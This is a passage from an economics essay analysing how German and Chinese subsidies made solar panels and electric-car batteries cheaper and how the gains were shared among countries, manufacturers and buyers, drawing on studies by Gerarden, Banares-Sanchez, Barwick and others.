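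Real solar markets resemble the 15-firm case more than the three-firm case. During the years Gerarden studied, no company in his sample had more than 13% of world sales. In 2021 the three largest manufacturers made about a third of the world's panels.

Governments can use trade barriers to keep lower prices from reaching buyers. The European Union imposed duties on Chinese panels, and in December 2013 it agreed with China on a minimum import price. Manufacturers that sold above that price, and within a yearly quota, were exempt from the duties. Both measures ended in 2018. So for almost five years, Germans couldn't benefit fully from a price decline they had helped pay for.

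American tariffs had a similar effect. Houde and Wang, cited by Gerarden and colleagues, found that prices for home solar buyers in the United States rose by more than the amount of the tariffs, while domestic manufacturers gained very little. Chinese companies responded by opening factories in Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand and shipping panels to America from there, so the tariffs helped spread production to more countries.

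### What stays local

Panels can be shipped, but installation, permitting and grid connection have to be done locally, and experience with German building rules doesn't help much in other countries. In 2022 a complete solar system cost an average of $0.72 per watt in China, $0.77 in Italy and Spain, and $1.12 in the United States, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures cited by Gerarden and colleagues. Tariffs explain some of the American figure, but differences this large would be hard to sustain if the whole system could be shipped.

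Two studies of California, one by Bollinger and Gillingham and one by Bradt, found that solar installers' costs fell with their own experience and with that of competing firms. Bollinger and Gillingham estimated that California's subsidies cost more than they were worth, while Bradt's preliminary results suggest that Californians gained more than they spent. Some of the knowledge may have reached installers outside California, but neither study measured that.

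Local learning benefits a country that pays early, because free riders can't get much of it. German installers who became fast and cheap in 2008 were still working in Germany when panels became cheap too. Their lower installation costs increased the share of the total savings that Germany kept.

### Why wind power spread differently

Wind turbines also became much cheaper after a few countries subsidized them, but the savings didn't spread to other countries in the same way. Solar panels improved through many small changes to materials, efficiency and factory methods. Wind power improved mainly because manufacturers built larger turbines, which catch more wind but are harder to move. The value of trade in wind equipment has been roughly a tenth of that in solar products.

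As a result, turbine makers tend to build close to their customers. European companies supply most of the turbines in Europe, and Chinese companies supply almost all of those in China. American companies supplied about half of the turbines installed in the United States between 2021 and 2023, and European companies, which make some of their components in North America, supplied nearly all the rest. Distant buyers therefore benefit from cheaper turbines only when a company opens a factory near them or a local firm learns to build turbines.

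Gerarden and colleagues describe work by Covert and Sweeney, who found that Chinese wind turbine makers entering the market in the late 2000s benefited from the earlier production experience of foreign firms. By 2023 China had about two thirds of the world's capacity to make nacelles, the housings on top of the tower that hold the machinery. Among the developers who plan and build wind farms, learning seems to spread only to others nearby, and the effect is small.

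High shipping costs for wind turbines helped the countries that subsidized wind power early keep their manufacturers. European governments supported solar and wind power in much the same way, mainly through feed-in tariffs that also covered foreign-made equipment. European solar manufacturing shrank under Chinese competition, but European turbine makers are still major producers. Denmark was an early subsidizer of wind power, and a 2003 study by Hansen, Jensen and Madsen concluded that the resulting turbine industry had been worth more than it cost.

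The five largest turbine companies took almost two thirds of global orders in 2021, and regional markets are even more concentrated. This is bad for buyers because, by the price formula above, a few large sellers can keep prices further above their costs than 15 small ones can. So if a technology is hard to ship, both its manufacturers and the country that paid to make it cheaper may keep more of the saving.

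### When German demand made panels dearer

All of these channels carry lower costs from one country to another, but German demand also raised prices abroad during the silicon shortage of 2004 to 2007. Panels need far more silicon than chips do. Morris notes that chips are measured in square millimetres and panels in square metres. Manufacturers may have been learning in those years, but this did little to lower the prices buyers paid.

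The harm was real, but it was probably small compared with the later savings. Buyers outside Germany took about 1,500 MW of panels in 2007, according to Solarbuzz. If the shortage raised prices by $1 per watt, an invented figure used for illustration, those buyers paid $1.5 billion too much that year, and others who wanted panels went without. At the volume the world installed in 2024, a saving of one cent per watt is worth about $6 billion a year. The later savings did not help people who overpaid in 2007 and never bought another panel.

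The shortage also did some good, because high prices led companies to build silicon plants. Booms in Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic came and went after 2008, but Germany, which Morris calls the buyer of last resort, kept buying what the new factories produced.

In Gerarden's data for 2010 to 2015, a 10% fall in the price of silicon was associated with a 6 to 7% fall in the cost of making panels of the same efficiency. If German demand paid for many of the silicon plants, as seems likely, then the same demand that helped cause the shortage also helped lower silicon prices later.

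### An estimate of the German effect

Gerarden tried to estimate what would have happened without the subsidies. He divided the world into four markets (Germany, Japan, the United States and everywhere else) and tracked 15 manufacturers, which made about 70% of conventional silicon panels, in each quarter from 2010 to 2015.

Manufacturers don't publish what it costs them to make a panel, so he inferred it from the first of the two formulas above. If panels sell for $1 per watt and $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, the formula gives a cost of 90 cents per watt for a firm with 15% of the market and 98 cents for a firm with 3%. He is therefore assuming that firms that sell more have lower costs.

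Gerarden measured innovation by the efficiency of each firm's best panel, meaning the fraction of the sunlight hitting it that it converts to electricity. A more efficient panel produces more watts from the same glass, silicon and aluminium, and materials made up about two thirds of the cost. In the United States, the median new panel converted 14.1% of the sunlight in 2010 and 17.0% five years later. He found that firms with more efficient panels had lower costs than other firms.

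Finally, he inferred what an improvement costs a firm from how often firms made one, which was slightly less than once a year. If improvements had been very cheap, firms would have made them more often. He estimates that each cost about $109 million, though the data are consistent with anything from $56 million to $202 million.

In the model, subsidies lead to innovation by increasing firms' sales. An improvement that saves 1 cent per watt is worth $20 million a year to a firm that sells 2 GW, and takes more than five years to pay for itself. If subsidies double the firm's sales, the improvement pays for itself in less than three years. The firm is then more likely to invest in it, which lowers the cost of supplying every customer, including those in countries without subsidies.

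Gerarden ran the model again with all subsidies removed. If costs had fallen anyway, the world would have bought 51% fewer panels over the six years. German subsidies account for about a quarter of that difference. When he also allowed for firms innovating less without subsidies, purchases were 78% lower and prices fell only about a third as much as they did in the model with subsidies.

To isolate Germany's effect on other countries, he removed only the German subsidies and left the rest in place. Firms invested less often and their costs stayed higher. He then asked how many fewer panels each market would have bought at those higher costs, while keeping every country's demand, including Germany's, at its subsidized level. This excludes the panels that Germans bought simply because the tariff made them profitable. At first, most of the extra purchases due to German-induced innovation were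 in Germany. But over the whole period, 86% were in other countries. (The 2025 review gives the figure as 88%.)

### What the 86% leaves out

The 86% figure counts extra panels, so it doesn't imply that Germany captured 14% of the benefit. Suppose people buy 100 GW at a high price and 120 GW at a lower one. The lower price adds 20 GW of adoption, but it also saves the buyers of the first 100 GW the full difference in price. If demand changes evenly between the two prices, those savings are about 90% of the total gain to buyers, and the 86% figure leaves them out. It also leaves out the benefit to Germans when a panel in India replaces coal power and lowers emissions.

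Germany bought about 13% of the panels in Gerarden's sales data. Since panels got cheaper everywhere, one would expect most of the extra purchases to occur outside Germany, where most of the customers were. The model helps explain why panels got cheaper, but the split of extra purchases between Germany and other countries mostly reflects market size.

More importantly, the study starts in 2010, so it leaves out the years when Germany made up half of the world market and presumably had the most influence on manufacturers. Even if it had covered those years, the model couldn't have described the silicon shortage, because it assumes that firms have spare capacity and that higher demand therefore doesn't raise the price. That is reasonable for 2010 to 2015, when firms were rarely producing all they could, but not for 2006. The model also takes the price of silicon as given, so it leaves out any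 savings from silicon plants that German demand had paid for.

Gerarden's model is also limited because it uses efficiency to measure innovation. Depending on the method, he finds that better efficiency explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs from 2010 to 2015, and he built the model on a cautious estimate near the bottom of that range. The great majority of the cost decline therefore came from other sources, and the model can't show directly how much of that remaining decline was due to subsidies.

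### Did manufacturers take most of the benefit?

Critics of the subsidies often suggest that the money ended up with panel makers, especially Chinese ones, which had subsidies of their own. Gerarden's results allow a rough test of this claim. He calculated how much consumer subsidies worldwide increased buyers' gains and manufacturers' profits, and the value of the pollution the subsidies avoided. The figures cover 2010 to 2029, so many are forecasts, and he discounts future years to give a total in 2010 dollars.

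| What the subsidies are assumed to do | Gain to buyers | Manufacturers' profits | Avoided climate damage | Climate damage and local air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise demand only | $25 billion | $2.5 billion | $13 billion | $47 billion |
| Also raise panel efficiency | $26 billion | $2.5 billion | $13 billion | $49 billion |
| Lower all production costs in proportion | $69 billion | $3.3 billion | $24 billion | $90 billion |

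Economists call the gain to buyers *consumer surplus*, the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they did pay.

Gerarden prefers the estimate in the last row, which assumes that subsidies sped up every other kind of cost reduction by the same proportion as they sped up improvements in efficiency. If efficiency would have improved only a third as much without subsidies, then all other savings would also have been a third as large. He calls the result "somewhat speculative". In the second row, which uses only the effect he estimated directly, innovation adds $1 billion to the gain to buyers. Nearly all of the further $43 billion in the last row comes from the assumption.

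The comparison between buyers and manufacturers is much less sensitive. Buyers gain about 21 times as much as manufacturers in the last row and about 10 times as much in the other two. The claim that manufacturers took most of the benefit is wrong on all three estimates.

But the model's assumptions make this result likely. It has 15 firms selling identical panels, and such firms can't keep much of a cost reduction that they all share. The buyers' gain also presumably includes some of the subsidy money, since a feed-in tariff raises what people will pay for a panel, and the table doesn't subtract the cost of the subsidies. The profits include only those of panel makers. Silicon producers and equipment suppliers may have done better, and wages in panel factories aren't counted, although Lomborg's complaint was about jobs.

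The critics have a stronger case for the years before the study begins. From 2004 to 2007, panels were scarce and prices stayed high, so companies that sold silicon, or had long contracts to buy it cheaply, could keep much of what German customers paid.

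## How China paid for cheap solar panels and batteries, and what it kept

Chinese solar panel makers gained much of their early experience from German orders and relied on foreign machines and methods, but China was not simply a free rider, because its governments also spent heavily on the industry. If those governments gained more than they spent, they had good reason to pay regardless of what other countries did.

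### What Chinese cities paid for

The central government sets priorities in its Five-Year Plans, but city governments did much of the early work of building the solar industry. They offered panel makers tax breaks, cheap land, cheap loans and cash. Cities compete hard for factories because officials' careers depend partly on local economic growth.

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026), in *Ray of Hope?*, estimate what these subsidies achieved between 2004 and 2020. They searched a database of Chinese laws and found 78 city policies that stated the size of the subsidy. The first dates from 2007, and 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one by 2020. Most of the policies were *demand subsidies*, which pay people to install panels, as the German tariff did. *Production subsidies* pay manufacturers, as when Hefei offered in 2018 to cover 12% of the cost of a new production line. *Innovation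 subsidies* reward research, as when Guilin gave firms 10,000 yuan if their research centre earned a provincial certificate.

Cities with a promising solar industry may be more likely to subsidize it, so a simple comparison of cities with and without subsidies would be misleading. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues instead compared each group of cities that adopted a subsidy policy in the same year with a weighted mix of cities that never adopted one. They chose the weights so that the mix had followed the same trend as the group until that year. Suppose patents rise from 10 to 30 a year in an adopting city and from 10 to 18 in the mix. The estimated effect of the subsidy is then 12 extra patents a year, which is the city's increase of 20 minus the mix's increase of 8.

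| Kind of city subsidy | Approximate effect on patents by local solar firms |
|---|---|
| Any | +64% |
| Demand | +27% (could be chance) |
| Production | +139% |
| Innovation, always combined with production | +189% |

The first row means about eight more patents a year for the average city. Local firms' revenue, production capacity and exports rose too, and the effects lasted for at least 13 years. The effect on patents was about as large when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues weighted them by how often later patents cited them. This suggests that firms weren't just filing worthless patents to please officials, which they could have done because patents are easy to get in China. The method can't rule out that some cities introduced subsidies because officials knew a big factory was coming.

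Demand subsidies gave cities cleaner air but did little for local manufacturers. A city that pays for installation is in much the same position as Germany was, because its residents can buy panels made elsewhere.

These results bear on the dispute between Kupers, who defended buying panels early, and Lomborg, who wanted research first. They support Kupers in that production subsidies raised patenting even without money for research, and many of the new patents described cheaper or more reliable ways to make panels. But Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also conclude that innovation subsidies gave China the most for its money, which is closer to Lomborg's view. This conclusion is less secure because no city offered innovation subsidies on their own, so the researchers needed a model to separate their effect from that of production subsidies.

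### Did China get its money back?

A subsidy in one city might only take business from firms in another. In slides for a July 2026 talk, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that patents also rose by about 45% in cities next to those with subsidies. Firms seem to have learned more from their subsidized neighbours than they lost to them. But this comparison would miss business that subsidized factories took from firms far away.

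Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of the whole country, in which solar firms compete for customers and learn from each other, and ran it with and without the city subsidies. In the model, the subsidies account for 45% of the increase in solar innovation, 38% of the increase in revenue and half of the fall in solar prices. They write that each dollar of subsidy gave Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, through cheaper energy and export growth.

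In the terms used earlier, $sB + A$ was 1.65 times $C$. On this estimate, China as a whole had reason to pay even if no other country contributed. Including the value of avoided carbon dioxide roughly doubles the benefit. That value usually counts damage worldwide, so much of the added benefit probably goes to people outside China.

The $1.65 figure depends on an estimate of what cities spent, because the policy documents don't give the total. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues inferred the size of the subsidies from how strongly local industry responded, then checked the result against limited accounting data from firms. If cities wasted more than the model implies, for example on factories that failed, the true return was lower.

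German and other foreign buyers could deserve credit for more than the other half of the price decline. The two shares needn't add up to 100%, because removing either the subsidized factories or their customers might have prevented much of the same decline. China's solar industry began by making panels for export, and a subsidized factory in 2008 would have been worth much less without subsidized customers in Europe.

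### What happened to solar research elsewhere

These are all benefits to China. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues say the effect on the rest of the world is an open question, because China may have driven foreign firms out of the market that would have made discoveries.

Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, find evidence that competition from subsidized Chinese exporters reduced patenting by solar firms elsewhere. Companies usually patent an invention in the countries where they expect to sell it, so they used the patents each non-Chinese firm held before the subsidies to work out which markets it depended on. Firms whose markets were also important to Chinese exporters faced more competition from them. From 2013 onwards, these firms' patenting was lower relative to that of less exposed firms than it had been in 2007, and the gap widened over time.

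In a model with two regions, calibrated to China and the United States, Chinese subsidies at first make panels cheaper and speed up the switch to solar power. But they also shift solar research from the United States to China. If American researchers are more productive, solar technology may eventually be worse, and emissions higher, than without the subsidies.

Gentile and colleagues describe the model as unfinished. Its prediction of long-run harm depends on the assumption that Americans keep the research lead they had before the subsidies, and they see no reason to believe that productivity has stayed constant. There is good reason to think it hasn't, since China now wins almost half of the world records for solar cell efficiency, according to Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, and won none before 2005. The long-run harm therefore looks doubtful, but the finding that foreign firms patented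 less doesn't depend on the model.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, is more concerned about the designs that companies abandoned. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* describes how the solar industry was trying several alternatives to the standard silicon panel in the mid-2000s. Thin-film panels, one of these alternatives, convert less sunlight into electricity, but many people expected them to become much cheaper to make. Sharp in Japan and Q-Cells in Germany invested in them, and several American start-ups each raised at least $100 million. Thin film passed 10% of the world market in 2007, and some analysts predicted it would reach 25 or 30% within five years.

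Chinese companies' share of the world's solar cells rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, and the price of silicon panels collapsed. ITIF argues that subsidized competition deprived foreign firms of the profits and investment they needed for research, and drove many of them out of business. The world got cheap silicon panels, but it may have lost or delayed a better technology.

Nobody knows what thin-film panels would have cost after ten more years of work, and ITIF concedes that investors may have been wrong about them. Konarka, an American start-up working on organic cells, claimed in 2008 that it could make 1 GW a year by 2010, though its cells were not very efficient. The thin-film boom also overlapped with the silicon shortage, which made panels with little or no silicon look especially attractive. That advantage would probably have shrunk once new plants made silicon cheap, regardless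 of who built the panels.

Still, ITIF's general point seems right. A new kind of panel starts out expensive and has to compete with one whose makers have had decades to learn how to lower costs. Any subsidy that helps makers of the standard panel gain experience and lower their costs widens the cost gap. This applies to German subsidies as well as Chinese ones, because silicon panels had well over 90% of the market when German households were the main customers.

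### Too many factories

The cities that competed to attract solar factories are now reluctant to lose them. China can make about twice as many solar products as the world buys, according to a Rhodium Group analysis cited by Grist, and its capacity could double again if companies build everything they have announced. pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the major Chinese manufacturers are losing money. Their combined losses rose from about $4.4 billion in 2024 to almost $5.5 billion in 2025.

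The losses continued in 2026. Three of the largest companies, Tongwei, LONGi and JA Solar, together expected to lose between 10.6 and 12.1 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion) in the first half of the year, according to *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Xiao, 2026). *China's solar slump deepens, raising warning signs for energy storage* (Huang, 2026) reports that investors are watching for similar problems in batteries and electric vehicles.

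Beijing has tried for years to stop the price wars and limit new factories, with little success. Grist reports that regional governments have hesitated to cut back and that some manufacturers built factories illegally. A city that closes its panel plant loses the jobs and tax revenue, while the resulting higher prices help manufacturers everywhere. Each city would therefore prefer that another city close its plant, so cutting capacity is also a free-rider problem.

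*China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount* (Slav, 2026) reports that the central government also cancelled a tax rebate for companies that export panels in April 2026. Ending the rebate makes exports more expensive, so foreign buyers get less help from Chinese taxpayers. Module prices are now 10 to 30% above their 2025 level, but manufacturers are still losing money. Demand in China has also fallen, with 72 GW installed in the first half of 2026, against 212 GW a year earlier, when developers were rushing to finish projects before a change in electricity pricing. The manufacturer JA Solar said that the policies to cut capacity and merge companies had not yet had their full effect.

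The estimate of a 65% gain stops in 2020, so it doesn't include these losses, which may offset the gain. But the money manufacturers lose goes to their customers, and about 60% of the capacity installed in 2025 was in China. If buyers shared the benefit in proportion to installed capacity, only about $2 billion of that year's losses went to foreigners.

The losses are also small per panel. Factories in China made 627 GW of modules in 2024, so that year's $4.4 billion in losses comes to 0.7 cents per watt, about 1% of what a complete solar system in China cost in 2022. Including smaller companies' losses would raise that figure somewhat, and prices would have to rise further for investors to make a profit. Even so, foreign buyers would probably keep most of their savings if Chinese companies stopped selling below cost.

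### How much each region kept from its battery subsidies

The 65% figure compares what Chinese citizens gained with what they paid. It doesn't give China's share of the total gains, because it leaves out what foreigners gained. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates both for electric-car batteries, using data from 13 countries with more than 95% of the world's electric-car sales from 2013 to 2020.

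Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from car prices. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to prices and used this to work out how much of the price was markup by carmakers and battery suppliers. To measure the effect of experience, they used differences in subsidies between countries, because a supplier's size could simply reflect efficiency it had from the start. A supplier whose batteries went into cars for countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. The costs of such suppliers also fell faster, as expected if experience lowers costs.

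The estimated learning rate is 9.2% in the current version of the paper, compared with 8.6% in November 2024 and 7.5% in January 2025. All three estimates are well below the 18 to 20% often quoted for solar panels, partly because Barwick and colleagues separate the effect of experience from the effects of general technical progress, larger factories and cheaper materials.

Even a 9.2% learning rate made subsidies much more effective. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the revised results from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that subsidies without learning would have raised electric-car sales by 28%, and learning without subsidies by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%. Subsidies led suppliers to make more batteries, which lowered costs and led to more car sales.

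Barwick and colleagues used the model to simulate how each region's subsidies affected the market. They added up the resulting changes in consumer surplus and company profits worldwide, subtracted the cost of the subsidies, and calculated each region's share of the total. The total doesn't include avoided pollution.

- American subsidies of $13.1 billion produced a worldwide gain of $16.5 billion after costs. The United States and Canada kept 49% of it, in cheaper cars for buyers and cheaper batteries for carmakers. Japan and South Korea, which made many of the batteries, got 28%, and China got 3%.
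- European subsidies of $16.4 billion produced a gain of $11.6 billion after costs, and the EU kept 26%. Europeans bought more imported cars. Many European governments also paid the same amount for every electric car, whereas American subsidies rose with the size of the battery, which did more for buyers.
- China kept 92.6% of the gain from its own subsidies, because it imported few electric cars and most of its carmakers bought Chinese batteries.

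The gain is calculated after subtracting the cost of the subsidies, so Europe's 26% doesn't mean that it lost money. If the cost is charged to the region that paid it, as seems natural, Europe recovered its $16.4 billion and gained about $3 billion more. The United States and Canada had a net gain of about $8 billion.

The condition $sB > C$ uses the share of the benefit before costs. Measured that way, Europe kept about 69% and North America about 72%. But much of the benefit to local car buyers was the subsidy money itself, so the lower figures of 26% and 49% better show how the additional value spread.

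The figure for China probably overstates how much it keeps today. SCCEI reports that Chinese batteries were in almost none of the electric-car models sold outside China in 2016, but in 4% in 2019 and 11% in 2020, the last year of data. Foreign buyers have presumably gained more since then. To build its industry, China spent more than $230 billion on electric-vehicle subsidies from 2009 to 2023, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Electric Vehicle and Battery Industries?* (2024).

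The companies that do the learning keep much less of the benefit than their countries do. Barwick and colleagues estimate that CATL, China's leading battery supplier, captures 22% of the total surplus from its own additional learning, and Panasonic of Japan 21.7%. Carmakers, car buyers and others get the rest. A company that keeps a share $s$ of the benefit would pay for more experience on its own only if the total benefit exceeded $1/s$ times the cost. For CATL, the benefit would have to be more than about 4.5 times the cost.

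### Tying subsidies to domestic batteries

A government can capture a larger share of the benefit of its subsidies by excluding foreign products. Germany's tariff covered panels from any country, and 86% of the additional purchases that Gerarden traced to innovation induced by Germany's subsidies were in other countries. By contrast, from January 2016 to June 2019, China subsidized electric car purchases only if the battery came from a supplier on a government list, and every supplier on it was Chinese.

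This local content rule, known as the whitelist, worked quickly. Barwick and colleagues report that the share of electric cars sold in China with Chinese batteries rose from less than 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019, then fell after the rule ended. CATL and BYD, the two largest Chinese suppliers on the list, grew much faster than Panasonic, LG and Samsung.

Other countries paid for some of this. The whitelist moved production from Japanese and South Korean suppliers to Chinese ones, whose costs were higher at the time. The EU, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada together lost $7.64 billion, according to the revised results that SCCEI reports. The paper's first version estimated $5.88 billion, so the exact figure is uncertain.

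Chinese car buyers lost too, because they paid higher prices. Carmakers lost at first but gained later, as domestic batteries got cheaper. The battery suppliers gained enough to leave China better off overall, but Barwick and colleagues think this depended on timing. They simulated the same rule delayed by five years, to 2021–2024, and found that consumers would have lost more than the suppliers gained.

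Under the learning-rate formula, the rule lowers a supplier's costs much more if it takes effect early. Suppose it gives a Chinese supplier additional orders for 3 gigawatt-hours of batteries. If the supplier has made only 1 gigawatt-hour before, its cumulative production doubles twice, and at a learning rate of 9.2% its costs fall by about 18%. If it has already made 30, the same orders lower its costs by only 1.3%. Buyers lose access to foreign batteries in both cases, but they get very little in return in the second.

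In the United States, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 also tied car subsidies to where the battery's parts and minerals came from. The simulation covered Chinese suppliers, which had a lot of experience by 2021, so it doesn't show that the United States acted too late. A new American supplier would have little experience, so its costs could still fall a lot as it made more batteries. But it would be further behind its foreign rivals than CATL was in 2016, so American buyers might have to pay more while it catches up.

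A payer can also capture a larger share of the benefits and still gain less. Suppose an open subsidy creates $20 billion of benefits and the payer gets half. A local content rule raises the payer's share to 90% but cuts the total to $10 billion, because the most efficient suppliers can't take part. The payer now gets $9 billion instead of $10 billion. It should care about $sB$, its share times the total benefit, and a rule that raises $s$ can easily lower $B$.

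### What importing countries gain and lose

China's subsidies and local content rules helped it become the main supplier of both panels and batteries. Other governments worry that China will use this position against them. Kessing argues that importing countries may be better off with a single supplier. As described earlier, a supplier that also cuts its own emissions has reason to sell green goods below cost.

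The ten-country example from the discussion of inventors shows how this affects importers. Each country still has 100 units of income, and its welfare is still its consumption multiplied by total emission cuts, but now one country makes all the equipment for cutting emissions. One unit of cuts costs it one unit of income, and it charges the other nine a price $p$. In equilibrium each importer consumes $pG$, where $G$ is the total of all cuts, and the supplier consumes $G$. The world's 1,000 units of income have to pay for this consumption and for the cuts, so

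$$1000 = 9pG + G + G, \qquad G = \frac{1000}{2 + 9p}.$$

| Price to importers | Cuts by each importer | Cuts by the supplier | Total cuts | Importer's welfare | Supplier's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% above cost | 7.9 | 16.2 | 87.3 | 97 | 92 |
| At cost | 9.1 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% below cost | 10.5 | 0.5 | 94.8 | 103 | 109 |

With a 5% discount, the supplier almost stops cutting its own emissions, and each importer cuts about 15% more than it did when paying full cost. Kessing accepts that the supplier is strategically exploiting the importers, who consume slightly less. But the importers still end up better off than at full cost, because their cuts cost less and they benefit from each other's cuts. If the supplier raises the price instead, both it and the importers lose.

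The result weakens when people buy green goods for their own benefit, as many buyers of solar panels do. Kessing finds that the supplier then has reason to subsidize exports only if buyers can easily replace that private benefit with something else. If they can't, the supplier may do better by charging them more.

China may not fit the model, because the discount works only while the supplier has emissions cuts of its own to give up. Kessing notes that China accounted for 95% of the world's new coal plant construction in 2023. And Chinese panels are cheap mainly because many companies are competing for too few customers. When the government intervened in export prices in 2026, it raised them by ending the tax rebate.

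The model also assumes that the supplier always delivers. An importer that fears a sudden export ban may reasonably pay more for panels and batteries from elsewhere and give up some of the gain in the table.

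## Why Germany paid, and whether it was worth the cost

China's subsidies may well have repaid China, because most of the factories and many of the customers ended up there. Germany is a harder case because it has about 1% of the world's people and its feed-in tariff did nothing to keep panel factories at home. By the rule that $B/C$ must exceed $1/s$, a country that captures little of the benefit should pay only if the total benefit is many times the cost. So either Germans expected something else in return, or they didn't know how much they had agreed to pay, and there is evidence for both.

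### What Germans expected in return

*Germany's Green Industrial Policy* (Lütkenhorst and Pegels, 2014) describes the *Energiewende*, the country's move from nuclear and fossil energy to renewables, as meant to protect the climate, make German firms leaders in renewable technology, and create jobs in growing markets. The last two aims are part of the side benefits, $A$, in the condition $sB + A > C$.

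The hope of building a German solar industry looked reasonable for a while. In energynumbers.info's *Photovoltaics in Germany* (2010), Andrew Smith defended the tariff as industrial policy, pointing out that 48,000 Germans worked in solar power in 2008 and that a German company, Q-Cells, had become the world's largest producer that year. Q-Cells filed for insolvency in 2012. In *Is Germany's Energy Transition a case of successful Green Industrial Policy?* (2014), Pegels and Lütkenhorst compare solar with wind on competitiveness, innovation, jobs, emissions and cost, and find that wind seems to do better on all five. Supporting solar for the sake of German industry required no altruism, but it relied on the mistaken belief that Germany would keep making the panels. That mistake was easy to make because the same law also supported wind turbines, whose manufacturers stayed in Germany.

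Domestic politics can explain the law without assuming that Germany acted out of altruism or by mistake. Social Democrats and Greens had governed together since 1998. In a 2006 study of how the law came about, Staffan Jacobsson and Volkmar Lauber described how parliament had backed renewable energy despite often reluctant governments and opposition from coal and nuclear interests. A growing coalition of people who wanted renewable power or made a living from it supported parliament.

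The way Germany raised the money helped the law's supporters. In 2004, a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year paid about €20 through the levy for all renewable electricity, while the owner of a solar roof could collect €1,500. The owner therefore had far more reason to write to a member of parliament. The companies with the most to lose were heavy users of electricity, such as steel and aluminium works, and from 2003 parliament let the largest of them pay a reduced levy. That raised the rate for everyone else but placated the opponents who might have stopped the law.

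Germany's exit from nuclear power is a weaker explanation. The government agreed with the power companies in 2000 to close their reactors, and something had to replace them. That is a good reason to support renewables in general, but not to pay 50 cents a kilowatt-hour for solar power when wind cost 9. The panels Germany bought in 2007 produce about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year (assuming 900 hours of full output), roughly an eighth of what one large reactor produces.

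Some of the politicians behind the law wanted to help the rest of the world. Hermann Scheer, a Social Democrat who campaigned for it in parliament, had argued for years that solar power could replace fossil fuels everywhere. Morris puts spending on solar power at about €10 billion a year in the mid-2010s, which is comparable to the €12.5 billion spent on official development aid in 2014. But parliament never had to choose solar panels as a form of aid, and it probably wouldn't have approved €10 billion a year on those grounds.

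### How the bill outgrew the forecasts

Parliament never approved €10 billion a year on any other grounds either. Once it removed the limit on volume, the total cost depended on how many people chose to install panels.

An invented example shows how the subsidy bill can grow out of control. Suppose a system costs €4,000 per kilowatt and earns €387 a year, so it pays for itself in a little over ten years. A year later, panel prices have dropped and a new system costs €3,000. The tariff has fallen by only 9%, so the new system earns €352 a year and pays for itself in eight and a half years. More people buy systems, and electricity customers owe each buyer two decades of payments.

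Germans installed more than 7,000 MW of solar capacity in 2010 alone, more than in all the years up to 2008 combined, according to an article in IAEE Energy Forum. *Solarweltmeister Deutschland?* ("Germany, World Solar Champion?") puts the subsidies for systems installed from 2000 to 2010 at about €82 billion, almost three times an earlier forecast. It attributes the overrun to a worldwide glut that cut panel prices while the tariff stayed high. By the end of 2012 the total was almost €110 billion.

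So the size of the bill can't be explained without a mistake. Parliament meant to support solar power generously, but there is no sign that it meant to spend €110 billion. If it had foreseen that sum, it might have kept a limit on the volume of solar power it supported, and Germany would then have done less to make panels cheap. The overspending therefore gave other countries some of the benefit that would otherwise have required altruism from Germany.

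### Do small countries free-ride more?

The free-rider theory, which makes Germany's spending puzzling, may be wrong about how governments behave. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) looked for a pattern that free-riding should produce in *carbon prices*, the taxes or permit costs emitters pay per tonne of carbon dioxide.

In their model, countries differ only in population. A government that cares only about its own people sets the price

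$$\tau_i = P_i \, b'(A),$$

where $P_i$ is the country's population, $A$ is the total emission cuts of all countries, and $b'(A)$ is what one more tonne of cuts is worth to one person. The price should therefore be proportional to population. India has about 17 times as many people as Germany, so it should charge about 17 times as much. Letting countries form a climate coalition strengthens the prediction, because the largest ones are those that join.

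A government that cares about the whole world should set the same carbon price however large or small its country is. If other governments are selfish and each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the last, it should set a higher price than would be best if every country charged the same, to make up for what the others fail to do.

Schmidt and colleagues compared average carbon prices in 195 countries, mostly from 2020, counting a missing price as zero. Larger countries did not charge more. Each additional percentage point of world population was associated with a price 22 cents lower, a difference that could easily be chance. They found no size effect among the 45 European countries or when they left out China and India. They also found none among the 40 countries that had a carbon price, even after accounting for income, emissions per person, quality of government, dependence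 on fossil fuels and expected climate damage. They conclude that free-riding may matter less than other obstacles, such as fear of losing business to foreign competitors or lack of public support. In a survey they cite, climate experts named opposition from special interests as an obstacle most often.

This evidence is useful, but it doesn't rule out substantial free-riding. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, spread evenly over the world's people, a selfish country with 1% of the population should charge $1 a tonne and one with 2% should charge $2. The statistics for the 195 countries imply a margin of error of roughly 60 cents around the estimate of minus 22 cents per percentage point. They seem to exclude an increase of $1 per percentage point, but not one of 30 cents, which is what the model predicts if governments believe the damage is only $30.

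A carbon price is also only part of a country's climate policy. It doesn't include Germany's solar tariff, and the members of the European Union share one permit market, so their prices aren't independent decisions. Finding no link between population and carbon price wouldn't show that governments care about foreigners either, because coal companies and motorists may determine how high the price can go, regardless of population.

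The test mainly makes Germany's spending less surprising. Small countries often do more for the climate than their share of the benefit would justify, and domestic politics seems to explain this at least as much as concern for the rest of the world does.

### The account for Germany

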